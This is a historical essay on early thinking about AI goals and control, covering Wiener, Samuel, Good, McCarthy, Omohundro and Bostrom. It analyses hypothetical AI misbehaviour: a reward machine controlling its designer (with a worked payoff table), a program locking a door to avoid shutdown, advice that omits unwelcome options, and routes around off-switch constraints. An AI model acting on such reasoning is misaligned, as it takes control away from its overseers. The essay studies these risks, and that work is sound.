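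The taxi and the cancelled flight raise different objections. The taxi is a better way of reaching the goal, and a program could account for it by comparing costs. Someone who cancels a flight has decided that the goal is no longer worth reaching. Better planning would not help the advice taker in that case, because it takes the goal as given and only searches for a way to achieve it.

Bar-Hillel's main complaint was that even if a machine had millions of facts in its memory, no program could pick out the ones relevant to a given problem. He also attacked McCarthy's premise that "at" is transitive, meaning that if the desk is at home and home is in the county, then the desk is in the county. McCarthy's listed deduction doesn't use that premise.

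Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist, replied that logical consistency was irrelevant and the question was whether McCarthy could get the program to work the way he wanted. He added that he was defending McCarthy, not the programme. McCarthy asked whether "programme" meant a bunch of cards or a project you get money for.

In his formal reply, McCarthy said he had offered the example to help think about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. The logic was supposed to be faultless, though nobody could guarantee that the premises were true. He agreed that the model would need to be more complex to deal with practical problems, but he disagreed with Bar-Hillel about how hard that would be. McCarthy thought the conceptual difficulties were already present in the simple example, and that solving them would make it easy to add the complexity.

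That seems a good answer to the complaint about time and distance, which are more facts of the same sort, but it doesn't deal with the taxi. McCarthy counted the taxi among the ways the model failed to reflect the real world. But the rule doesn't compare plans, so more facts about taxis would only give it more plans to order. By his own account of where the difficulties lay, he could have found this problem in the simple example.

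Neither McCarthy nor Bar-Hillel connected any of this with goal specification, the problem of stating an aim so that a machine which pursues it does what people intended. Bar-Hillel was complaining about an unsound inference when he said he didn't think it would be wise to develop a programming language "so powerful" that a machine could arrive at McCarthy's conclusion, though out of context the remark sounds like a warning. He also doubted that McCarthy had taken even the first step towards a program that worked.

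## Wiener, Samuel and Good, 1950 to 1965: the question of what machines are told to want

McCarthy's program would have sent Bar-Hillel's traveller to his car even if he had decided to cancel his flight. Thirteen months after that exchange, on 27 December 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener lectured in Chicago on a more serious version of the same problem, in which a machine pursues an aim that its owner turns out not to want. Turing had said that machines might take control, but not what they would aim at. Wiener thought people would give machines their aims and would probably do it carelessly.

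### Wiener and the granting of wishes

Wiener (1894–1964) taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum traces Wiener's concern with the social effects of computers to the Second World War, when he worked on antiaircraft guns and helped to develop cybernetics, the science of feedback systems. A feedback system compares what is happening with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. Because every such system needs a target, Wiener may have been led to ask where machines' aims come from, a question Turing mostly didn't ask.

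In 1949 Wiener wrote an essay on the coming machine age, which went unpublished (Markoff 2013). His popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) already compared decision-making machines to the wish-granters of folk tales. He warned that a machine that cannot learn will take its instructions literally, and that one that can learn will not necessarily decide as people would have.

Wiener's full argument is in the Chicago lecture, which *Science* printed in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He begins by attacking the belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Hartree had said something similar in 1946, and Turing had replied that a machine can follow its program and still surprise the programmer. Wiener noticed that people also took comfort from this belief because they inferred that they could step in at any time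 and change what the machine was doing.

Wiener thought this was wrong because machines work so fast. He allowed that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but they may need years to understand what it did in an afternoon. A car may hit a wall before its driver has seen it and reacted. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than the driver, as long as it is faster at one task. Wiener could therefore worry about losing control without first showing, as Turing had tried to, that machines would outstrip people in general.

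A working off-switch doesn't solve the problem, because the owner of a fast machine may have no idea when to use it. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles and motor nerves but falls over because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Turing had imagined turning off the power "at strategic moments", which has the same weakness.

Wiener gives the example of a manufacturer who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. Even though the factory works as programmed, he may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

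Wiener says that magic in many stories works the same way, because it grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. The man gets what he asked for, but he had not thought to add that his son should live, because any human listener would have understood that without being told.

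Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A badly stated purpose and a machine that cannot be interrupted are each fairly harmless alone, but dangerous together. A factory owner who checks his stock every evening can correct a badly stated target before it does much harm, and he does not need to check if he has stated the target perfectly.

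Wiener worried most about nuclear war. He thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them, so its makers would have to train it on a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might find a policy that counted as a win in the game but destroyed the country. The coin agent's training went wrong in a similar way. In both cases, the machine learns in a substitute for the world, where success happens to coincide with something the trainers care about, and then acts in a setting where it may not.

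Wiener's second argument is weaker. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their duller Roman masters. Unlike the bottle factory example, this comparison assumes that the machine has interests of its own. A Greek philosopher had interests before anybody enslaved him, but a machine has none unless its construction or training supplies them. A critic could use this argument to accuse Wiener of believing in wilful machines.

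### Samuel's refutation

The critic was Arthur Samuel (1901–1990) of IBM, whose checkers program was Wiener's main evidence that machines could be original. Samuel published his reply in *Science* on 16 September 1960 and called it a refutation. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. According to Samuel, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

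Samuel's best argument compares a computer to a thermostat. He agreed that people should be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, but saw nothing mysterious in this. Someone who wants the house at 70°F in the morning should set the dial to 70 and not to 32. He can then go to sleep, because nothing in the furnace will change the setting to 32 during the night. He can't interfere while he is asleep, just as he can't interfere with a computer that works faster than he does, but he doesn't need to in either case.

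Samuel's claim that a machine does only what its programmer specified is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to rebel. It also implies that every disaster with a machine comes from a human mistake, which somebody can in principle find and correct. But Wiener's bottle factory doesn't rebel. Wiener was partly relying on the same claim, since doing only what was specified is also what makes the monkey's paw dangerous.

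Wiener and Samuel's underlying disagreement was about how hard it is to specify the right purpose. A thermostat is an easy case because its purpose is a single number, the owner knows which number he wants, and the furnace has only one way of reaching it. If the owner instead asked a machine to keep his family comfortable, and it could lock the doors, order fuel on credit and drug their tea, he would have to think of many conditions before he could safely leave it running. Samuel's argument gets weaker as purposes become vaguer and machines have more ways of achieving them, though his confidence was understandable in 1960, when most computers had narrow jobs.

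The "subsidiary intentions" are also less reassuring than Samuel seems to have thought. He trusted them because they derive from something the programmer chose, but a programmer can choose a goal without approving of everything that would help to achieve it. A machine whose purpose is to fill warehouses with bottles might derive, by sound rules, the intention of keeping its power on, which would be a case of instrumental convergence. The programmer is unlikely to foresee all such intentions, because he needs the machine largely to work out what he can't.

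(As for the choice between magic and an illusory will, Turing had already told BBC listeners that a brain might be a machine whose behaviour one could in principle calculate. He might not have minded the second option as much as Samuel expected. Wiener's argument about purposes needs neither.)

### What the checkers program showed

Samuel's program is a fair test of his own claim. As Wiener describes such machines, the simplest kind scores each possible move by adding up several factors, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move, with a fixed weight for each factor. It then makes the highest-scoring move. A learning machine also stops from time to time to work out from the record of past games which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and then uses those.

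According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, a checkers machine of this kind could clearly beat its programmer. *A brief history of AI* (2021) also reports that Samuel's program soon played better than he did, and calls it the first AI program based on reinforcement learning, or learning from success and failure.

Everything the program did followed from the games and from the factors and weight-adjustment rule that Samuel had supplied, so in that sense it produced nothing that had not been put into it. But Samuel could not have predicted its moves, or he would not have lost to it. Turing had drawn the same distinction in answer to Hartree.

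Wiener also exaggerated when he wrote that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could end a game whenever he liked, and losing at checkers did not mean losing control of anything important. His program is evidence that a machine can be better than its maker at a task, but it doesn't show whether the maker can stop it.

One of the program's faults may support Wiener's argument better than its victories do. Wiener reports that the checkers machines were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because they used the same strategy throughout the game, although factors that matter in the middle of the game matter less when few pieces are left. In an invented example, a machine gives itself 10 points for each piece it is ahead and 2 points for each move open to it, and has three kings against one. If it stays where it is, it has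 9 open moves and scores 20 + 18 = 38. If it closes in on the last piece, it has 6 open moves and scores 20 + 12 = 32. It will therefore stay where it is unless it can search far enough ahead to find the capture.

The machine is quite good at getting a high score, even though its play here could be called weak. Its maker wanted it to win, but could only write that goal into the choice of each move through factors that usually go along with winning.

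Samuel allowed one possible exception to his refutation. Some researchers hoped to build large networks of artificial neurons and train them by reward and punishment. Nobody would know the connections inside such a network, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. Samuel thought the existing networks were closer to a flatworm than to a man, but that if practical ones appeared, people would have to examine the matter more closely than he or Wiener had. Today's leading AI systems are networks of this kind, so his refutation was not meant to cover them.

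Samuel did not otherwise soften his position. In the abstract of a later article, *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments for an edition of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and said that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified.

Yet in the same comments Samuel praised a paper Wiener wrote in 1952, when Wiener was calmer. It said that a machine was dangerous as a "material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because it had a will of its own. Samuel thought this conclusion still held in 1981. It is close to what Wiener said in 1960, since choosing a foolish purpose is a human shortcoming, which the machine then carries out at great speed. A draft of the comments objects to "flaying the computer for man's failings",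 so by this stage the two men disagreed largely about blame, and the harm is the same whoever is blamed.

### I. J. Good and the debt to Turing

Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British statistician, had worked with Turing. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* dates his arrival at Bletchley Park to 27 May 1941. He joined Turing's section, Hut 8, which was trying to break the German navy's Enigma cipher. In 1953 he published a method of estimating how common different species are, and statisticians have named it after him and Turing.

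Good's writings from 1959 to 1965 on machines taking control don't document any debt to Turing for the idea, though the two may well have talked about it. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) does credit Turing, but on whether machines can think. It opens with his 1950 article in *Mind*, which Good thinks disposed of many philosophical objections and probably encouraged people to write learning programs. When Good discusses the rapid progress that would follow, he cites himself.

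The earliest item he cites is Good (1951), a review of Hartree's book of lectures on calculating machines. Good remarked that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it could do its own programming. The review appeared in the same year as Turing's two talks. Wiener doesn't mention Turing in his 1960 article either, and credits Samuel Butler with predicting a takeover.

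Good first set out the idea properly in a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is mostly about the brain and the perceptron, an early trainable network of artificial neurons. On the last page, Good supposes that somebody has spent $100,000,000 on a machine that can design a better one. He predicts that an "explosion" will then occur, machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work. Whether this leads to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race will, he writes, depend on how the machines handle it. He adds that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

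That sentence was in print eleven months before Wiener's article, but present-day surveys tend to overlook it. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) traces the concern with machines' objectives to Wiener. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks from AI, credits Wiener with the point about purposes and Good with the one about self-improvement, although Good made both on the same page. However, Good gave no argument for the point about purposes, and he does not seem to have thought it difficult to put into practice.

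Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), which lukeprog includes in his timeline, had already described machines with the directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They carry it out by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising people who resist. Good's proposed aim is nearly the same as theirs. Anyone who gave it to a powerful machine would still have to say what counts as serving people, and would risk having the request granted in a harmful way, like the wishes in "The Monkey's Paw".

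In the 1958 lecture, Good also defined learning, taking for granted that the aim stays fixed while every level of procedure can change. In his definition, an organisation with an aim, and a procedure for trying to achieve it, learns if experience leads it to improve the procedure. The method it uses to make these improvements is a procedure of type II, which it may also learn to improve, and so on. McCarthy had asked only a month earlier for an improving mechanism that could itself be improved.

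By 1962 he was writing that machines would need to be "properly 'motivated'" before anyone took their political and economic advice. He considered the objection that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He thought that perhaps machines could feel them, but he also pointed out that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives. This would also have been a good answer to Samuel, because a missile is dangerous to people in its path whether or not it has a will.

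### The first ultraintelligent machine

Good's best-known statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he based on talks from October 1962 and January 1963. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

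Good's argument rests largely on his definition. A machine that surpasses everybody at everything intellectual must also surpass the engineers who built it, but it doesn't follow that the improvements will continue. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more able than itself. If every successor manages another 10 per cent, the twentieth is nearly seven times as able as the original. If instead each percentage gain is half the size of the last, because the easy improvements come first, the series never gets more than about 21 per cent above the original. Good's argument requires something like the first pattern, and he gives no reason in the passage to expect it. In 1962, however, he had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and judged it "odds on" that it did not.

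Good was more careful with an economic objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because people can make human brains more easily by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that, if someone could build one, doubling the expense would produce an ultraintelligent one. He had similarly expected in the 1962 essay that a machine with a baby Newton's latent intelligence would cost only a small percentage more than one with an ordinary baby's. His estimate is not absurd, since Newton's brain presumably took about as many resources to make as anyone else's, but he was guessing about engineering that nobody had yet attempted.

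Good then writes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition.

Good's condition is strange because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. People would have less need of advice from a docile machine, which would presumably be honest, and a machine that wasn't docile might give advice that sounded just as good. They would therefore need an independent way to tell whether the machine was docile before relying on its advice, and Good does not offer one. He expected the machine to contain a large artificial neural network and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. A teacher using this method sees the pupil's answers, and Turing had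 already described a schoolmaster who had trouble seeing anything more.

Good was also unsure whether the machine would be good for people. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that J. M. Keynes was worth £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make people redundant.

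Good complained that people seldom made the point about an intelligence explosion outside science fiction. Science fiction writers had been making it for decades. Taylor and Dorin describe a 1935 story by John W. Campbell in which a human-like race builds a thinking machine and gives it the task of making better versions of itself. The machine looks after its makers so well that they degenerate, and eventually it leaves the planet for their own good.

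### What they add to Turing's five steps

Wiener, Samuel and Good add little except prices and dates to what Turing wrote about the possibility of intelligent machines. In 1958 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which means between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. Wiener made no such forecast, and expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of reasoning for a long time at least.

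Good explained how machines could overtake people, by each designing a machine better at designing machines. Turing had relied mainly on the points that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Good does not say where he got the terms "explosion" and "critical size". They may sound like an echo of Turing's super-critical pile, but John von Neumann had used both in 1949, in lectures on self-reproducing machines that lukeprog quotes.

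Wiener explained how people could lose control to a machine that wasn't trying to take it. In 1970, five years after his ultraintelligence paper, Good considered a machine that was trying to take control. In a passage that lukeprog also quotes, he argued, as Turing never had, that being ready to switch off the power isn't enough, because the machine could recommend who its operators should be. It could choose well-paid older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

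The problem of wrong aims is the largest addition, and Wiener deserves most of the credit for it because he gave reasons. But he and Good wrote mainly about aims that people put into a machine deliberately, whereas the coin agent acquired its aim in training without anyone putting it there. Nothing in Wiener's article is as close to that case as Turing's 1952 remark that teaching would have emotional by-products, which the teachers would then want to curb.

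Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. He also told scientists not to assume that "the faster we rush ahead" with new powers, the better. In 1958 Good recommended simulating intelligence on ordinary computers. He feared that the transition from having no good machines to having a great many would be very short, and thought this work would lengthen it and give people time to adapt. In 1962 he proposed a single machine under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines. He also thought that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead, though this would give a selfish machine more power. By 1965 he was in more of a hurry than Wiener, and began his paper with the claim that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent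 machine."

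## McCarthy from the 1970s: why he thought machines could be kept under control

Good hoped that a docile machine would tell people how to keep it under control. McCarthy also expected to ask intelligent machines for advice, and in the 1970s he gave reasons for thinking this would be safe. Most of them are in a letter of 21 April 1972 to Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had known Turing and Good at Bletchley Park. In eleven numbered points, McCarthy told Michie what position he would take at a conference at Serbelloni, in Italy.

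### The letter to Donald Michie

McCarthy thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. He didn't know how long this would take, and thought it could be anywhere from five to five hundred years, because some fundamental discoveries were missing and researchers had most likely not identified the fundamental problems. Writing such programs might require a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's.

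He expected people and machines to be equals only briefly. Science fiction often shows robots and men as partners, but he argued that a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computer. Good's machines overtake people by designing better machines, whereas McCarthy's argument needs only faster hardware. If the new computer is ten times as fast, a program that used to do a day's thinking in a day will do ten days' thinking, although nobody has improved the program. (Ten days of ordinary thinking may not add up to one of Newton's, so "much more intelligent" could be too strong.)

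McCarthy conceded this much but gave no general warning. He thought robots were unlikely to develop human-like goals of freedom or power, because human motivation is complicated and someone would have to deliberately simulate it. He considered it "easier and better" to program computers to tell people how to achieve goals subject to constraints.

The program in the letter stops once it has a plan, and a person decides whether to act on it, whereas McCarthy's advice taker of 1958 was to carry out any order it could deduce. McCarthy expected adequate safeguards, so that people would understand the consequences of following a computer's advice. He thought AI would help them understand the consequences of different policies much better than they did in 1972. He therefore thought it unlikely that people would hand decisions to computers and be startled by the results.

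The design partly answers Wiener. If the man in "The Monkey's Paw" had been able to ask how he could get £200, and had learned that the money would be compensation for his son's death, he would have looked for another way to raise it. He would not have needed to specify in advance that his son must not die. But any plan has more consequences than a person can read about, so the program must choose which ones to report, and to choose well it needs a good idea of what the person cares about. This is a version of Wiener's problem, though probably an easier one, since people can ask further questions when they have time.

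McCarthy concluded that policy on human-level AI could wait. By the time people understood AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the effects of different policies, and they could also ask the intelligent system itself. Like Good's suggestion, this one depends on the machine being honest. It also fits badly with what McCarthy had said about equality, because if a human-level machine becomes much cleverer with the next computer, governments might have only a few years to consult it and agree on a policy. McCarthy could reply that people would understand the machine before they built it, and so could start earlier, but whether they would understand it by then depends on how they build it.

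McCarthy thought the largest unknown was how AI would affect human motivation. He wondered whether there was an infinite amount to discover, and whether people would want to occupy the whole galaxy. He considered the suggestion that scientists should refuse AI's help, just as mountaineers don't count reaching a summit by helicopter. He replied that if science was going to become a game, it should do so later, because people had too many urgent problems to turn down help.

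### The reward button

McCarthy wrote that a lot depended on how people achieved AI. He wanted them to work out what intelligence is and then program computers accordingly, and he thought this approach was the most likely to succeed. The alternative was to build a system that improves itself in ways people don't understand, which he thought might be dangerous without precautions and understanding. He explained that if someone programs a machine to get its designer to press a reward button, it may be able to do this more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims".

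This is an early statement of the reward-tampering problem. Turing had proposed that a schoolmaster train a machine using keys for pleasure and pain, but he did not discuss what a clever machine might do to the schoolmaster.

In an invented example of this choice, a designer presses the button 8 times a day for good work. The machine could instead spend 30 days getting control of him, getting no presses in that time, and then make him press the button once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. The table gives the number of presses the machine can expect, depending on how far ahead it plans.

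| Days the machine plans ahead | Presses if it pleases the designer | Presses if it takes control of him |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 240 | 0 |
| 31 | 248 | 1,440 |
| 365 | 2,920 | 482,400 |

The machine would only need to plan one more day ahead to have a reason to make the attempt, even if it didn't dislike its designer or enjoy power. Over a year, the attempt would be worthwhile even with a one in a hundred chance of success, because it would still bring 4,824 presses on average.

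McCarthy added that the AI efforts of 1972 were too primitive to be dangerous, and he was surely right. But a machine that can plan only 30 days ahead will please its designer even if a better planner would not, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how its successors will behave.

The example assumes, as McCarthy did, that the machine's goal is to have the button pressed. Rewards do not necessarily give a machine that goal. Turing's P-type machine of 1948 had no representation of its teacher, and rewards only fixed entries in its table. A machine that learns from rewards might come to pursue them, or it might just keep doing whatever earned them. McCarthy's warning applies only if it pursues the rewards.

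The warning is hard to reconcile with his claim that a machine would seek power only if somebody deliberately programmed it to. In the button example, somebody gives the machine only the goal of getting button presses, and controlling the designer is a good way to get them. McCarthy confined the danger to systems that improve themselves in ways people don't understand, but a machine that people had programmed by hand and understood completely would have the same reason to control its designer if it had the same goal. Their understanding would help only if it led them to notice the problem in time.

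### The memorandum of 1973 and the draft of 1974

McCarthy was more confident a year later in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum for a meeting about AI research and support for it from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He wrote that machines would eventually be able to do any intellectual task that people can do, but faster and more reliably. He admitted that the evidence for this had hardly changed in twenty years. It rested on the general principle that intelligence is a mechanism, and that people can understand any mechanism and implement it on a computer.

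He also wrote that it would be possible to stop AI from getting out of hand "if people want to do so". He assumed that they would, because an uncontrollable AI would give nobody an advantage, even in a conflict. In this respect he considered AI less dangerous than nuclear or biological technology. He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" would use it successfully.

People could lose control of a machine by accident even if nobody would gain from it, just as dams burst because their builders make mistakes or try to save money. Conflict also gives people a reason to be less careful. Suppose a government believes that hurrying carries a one in twenty chance of producing a machine nobody can control, and that waiting gives its enemy an even chance of getting a controllable one first. It may well hurry, although nobody in the government wants an uncontrollable machine. So fear of the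 bad guys, whom McCarthy saw as the main danger, can make an accident more likely.

In 1973, McCarthy thought that people could and should do little about control yet, because methods of control should rest on a better understanding of intelligence. He compared the difficulty of getting that understanding to that of using DNA to make an artificial animal that has specified properties and breeds true. He meant the comparison only as a measure of difficulty, but it also fits a safe self-improving machine fairly well, since such a machine would need to have the aims its makers specified and pass them on to its successors.

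In May 1974 he drafted an article for general readers that opens with a sign in the car park of his Stanford laboratory that reads "CAUTION, ROBOT VEHICLE". He hoped for cars that would drive children and old people wherever they wanted to go. He also listed what people feared, beginning with cars that crash when a central computer breaks down or that take their passengers to the wrong place. The list also included the fears that somebody evil might use intelligent machines to take over the world, or that the machines might come to want the world for themselves. Even if nothing directly bad happened, people might lose their motivation once they knew that machines were smarter than they were.

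McCarthy promised to return to these fears later in the article, but he had already given his views on most of them. He had told Michie that machines were unlikely to want power and that the effect on motivation was unknown, and in the memorandum he had called the bad guys the main danger. The car that goes to the wrong place is a more ordinary case, since it could do so without any desire for power. It resembles Bar-Hillel's objection that the advice taker would send a man to the airport after he had cancelled his flight.

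### Whether his view changed

McCarthy's view of control changed little over the next thirty years. He still thought machines would have human-like motives only if people built them in, but he later gave a different reason against doing so.

McCarthy had a chance to discuss the dangers of computers in 1976, when he reviewed *Computer Power and Human Reason* by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) goes through the five main points McCarthy had found in the book, including that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people and that people should not program them to do certain tasks. None of the five is about losing control of machines. Weizenbaum denied having set any limit to a computer's intelligence. He had argued that computer intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence in some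 human affairs, and he opposed computer psychotherapy because he thought it would lead patients to see themselves as objects.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closer on misuse. Weizenbaum thought governments would use automatic speech recognition for snooping, which is the kind of danger McCarthy meant when he wrote about the bad guys. But Weizenbaum also called the Department of Defense, which was paying for much of McCarthy's research, "on the whole bad". McCarthy answered him in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976).

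In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), a draft article, McCarthy wrote that even human intelligence was not a limit for machines. He thought giving them emotions would be a bad idea, because people have enough trouble working out their duties to each other and to animals. He asked who would want "a bunch of whining robots" that have to go to jail when they behave badly. Here he worried that people would feel sorry for the machines, or that the machines would feel sorry for themselves.

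The same draft contains an example of a machine with the wrong aim, although McCarthy used it to make a different point. He imagined a home heating system that knows what temperature each family member prefers. When several of them share a room, it compromises using a formula for social rank, which the manufacturer's psychologists base on how loudly people speak. The details are in small print in a technical appendix, so someone who is uncomfortable might wonder whether the valve is stuck or the system considers grandpa more important. McCarthy wanted to show that people would need words like "thinks" and "wants" to understand such machines. But the example also shows that a system can work as designed and still favour whoever speaks loudest, which is probably not what the family wanted. Samuel's thermostat, with its single number on a dial, could not go wrong in this way.

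The fullest version of McCarthy's argument about emotions is in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), in a passage reprinted in the Technosexualities blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011). McCarthy supposed that people reason mostly with the ideas they are conscious of, and that emotions affect which ideas those are. Anger, for instance, brings up thoughts about its target and ways of attacking it. In people, chemicals control this process, and a programmer would have to make a special effort to imitate it. One way would be to store a number for the level of fear and let it affect which sentences the program reasons with. But McCarthy denied that human-level intelligence would automatically produce such a mechanism.

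Turing had used almost the same word in 1952, when he predicted that teaching a machine would produce emotional effects as a by-product. The two predictions are compatible because McCarthy was thinking of a robot whose designers choose its mechanisms, while Turing was thinking of one that acquires its dispositions through training.

McCarthy advised that if a robot had to react against people it considered harmful, its designers should make this reaction one of its goals, to be weighed against the others, rather than let it panic. He also wrote that they should keep its subgoals from becoming independent and dominating the larger goals they were meant to serve. This can happen in children, who may learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents and keep those ideas after pleasing their parents has stopped mattering.

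In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), McCarthy called many features of human self-awareness "bugs" that people would not want in computers. He also pointed out that a program can be far more self-aware than a person, because its designers can let it read all of its own state. One of his examples is an operating system that checks whether a program is generating possible passwords, which is a simple kind of safety monitoring.

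The same year, McCarthy finished *The Robot and the Baby* (McCarthy, 2004), a comic story about control. An addicted mother tells her household robot, R781, to love her neglected baby itself. The law forbids robots to have desires of their own, so R781 has none. It calculates that pretending to love the baby, who will otherwise die, is worth 0.002 more than obeying the rule against imitating a person. It makes itself a doll's face and gets the baby to drink. When the mother throws them both out, R781 refuses to give the baby to the police because she has not authorised anyone else to touch him. The manufacturer finds no malfunction and works out that raising one coefficient by 0.05 would have prevented the incident.

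R781 has no desires, yet it surprises its makers and defies armed police, which is easy to miss because the baby survives. McCarthy evidently knew that this could happen, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to think people would lose control. In the story, people can inspect R781's reasoning, download its memory and give it new orders.

The head of the manufacturer has a rule never to ask an AI system what to do, only what would happen if he took each possible action. McCarthy proposed essentially the same thing in 1972. The system describes 43 possible actions, and he picks one because he is sentimental about robots.

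### Does a machine need a desire for power?

Later writers agreed with McCarthy that machines need not have human-like motives, but disagreed that this was reassuring. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that it would be easier to build an AI that only counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. But the sand-counter would still have reasons to stay in existence, keep its goal and acquire resources, because these are useful for almost any final goal, a pattern called instrumental convergence.

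Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had made the argument in a talk in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro stresses that the programmer did not build in any self-protection. He says the argument applies to any sufficiently powerful system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and he explicitly includes theorem provers, the kind of program closest to McCarthy's own work.

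McCarthy's advice taker can illustrate this. Its only goal was to get the man to the airport. Suppose the program itself drives him there, and someone adds three premises: it can drive only while it is running, somebody is about to switch it off, and locking the door would keep that person out. Locking the door and then driving would now achieve the goal, so the program can deduce an order to lock the door. It uses the same rule it used to deduce the order to walk to the car, and none of its premises is a desire to survive.

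Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", a word that Bostrom thought misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Bostrom points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly recommends predicting a powerful AI the way one would predict a chess program, by asking which move is most likely to win.

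McCarthy's advice about subgoals would not prevent this. He was worried about a subgoal that outlives its purpose, as when someone saves money for a house and ends up a miser. The chess robot's interest in staying on remains a means to playing chess, and is dangerous for that reason. In McCarthy's story, R781 explains on television that robots have only wants secondary to the goals people give them, and Omohundro's argument requires only a want of that kind.

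McCarthy wanted programs with common sense, which would know about cars, people and their own mental states. Such a program could represent the plug as easily as the car. McCarthy could have answered that a chess program considers only moves on a board, which don't include pulling out a plug, but that is a good reply only for ordinary chess programs.

McCarthy's preference for programs that give advice was a better answer. If a program only lists plans and their consequences, "lock the door" is a line of text that somebody can read and reject. The program also does not need to keep running after it answers. This protection lasts only as long as people read the plans and make the decisions themselves, and Wiener had pointed out that machines may work too fast for that. People also have to trust the program's selection. The executive in McCarthy's story read about 43 actions, and something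 had to leave out all the others. If the program's goal were to have its advice accepted, leaving out anything that might make him reject it would serve that goal, much as controlling its designer served the goal of the machine with the reward button.

McCarthy also wanted constraints. Omohundro warns that an intelligent machine treats a barrier as a problem to solve, but this seems less worrying if the constraint is part of how the machine chooses plans. A program that rejects every plan involving the off-switch has no reason to look for a way around that rule. But the rule has to cover the right plans. If it only forbids the program to touch the switch, the program could ask somebody else to disconnect it. Omohundro gives a similar example, in which a machine averse to changing its own code builds another machine to do the work.

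Limiting the goal might not be enough either. Bostrom considers a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count and become slightly more certain of it each time, unless checking has some drawback or the machine has something better to do.

These arguments show that a machine can seek power without anyone having programmed a desire for it, but not that every intelligent machine will. To do so, a machine must have a goal that its continued operation would serve, know enough about its situation to see this, and be able to act. Designers who understood their machine could perhaps remove one of these conditions. Bostrom allows for this when he says people could predict a superintelligent machine's aims if its designers were competent enough to make it stably pursue the goal they chose. Omohundro (2008) likewise says the chess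 robot will be dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully".

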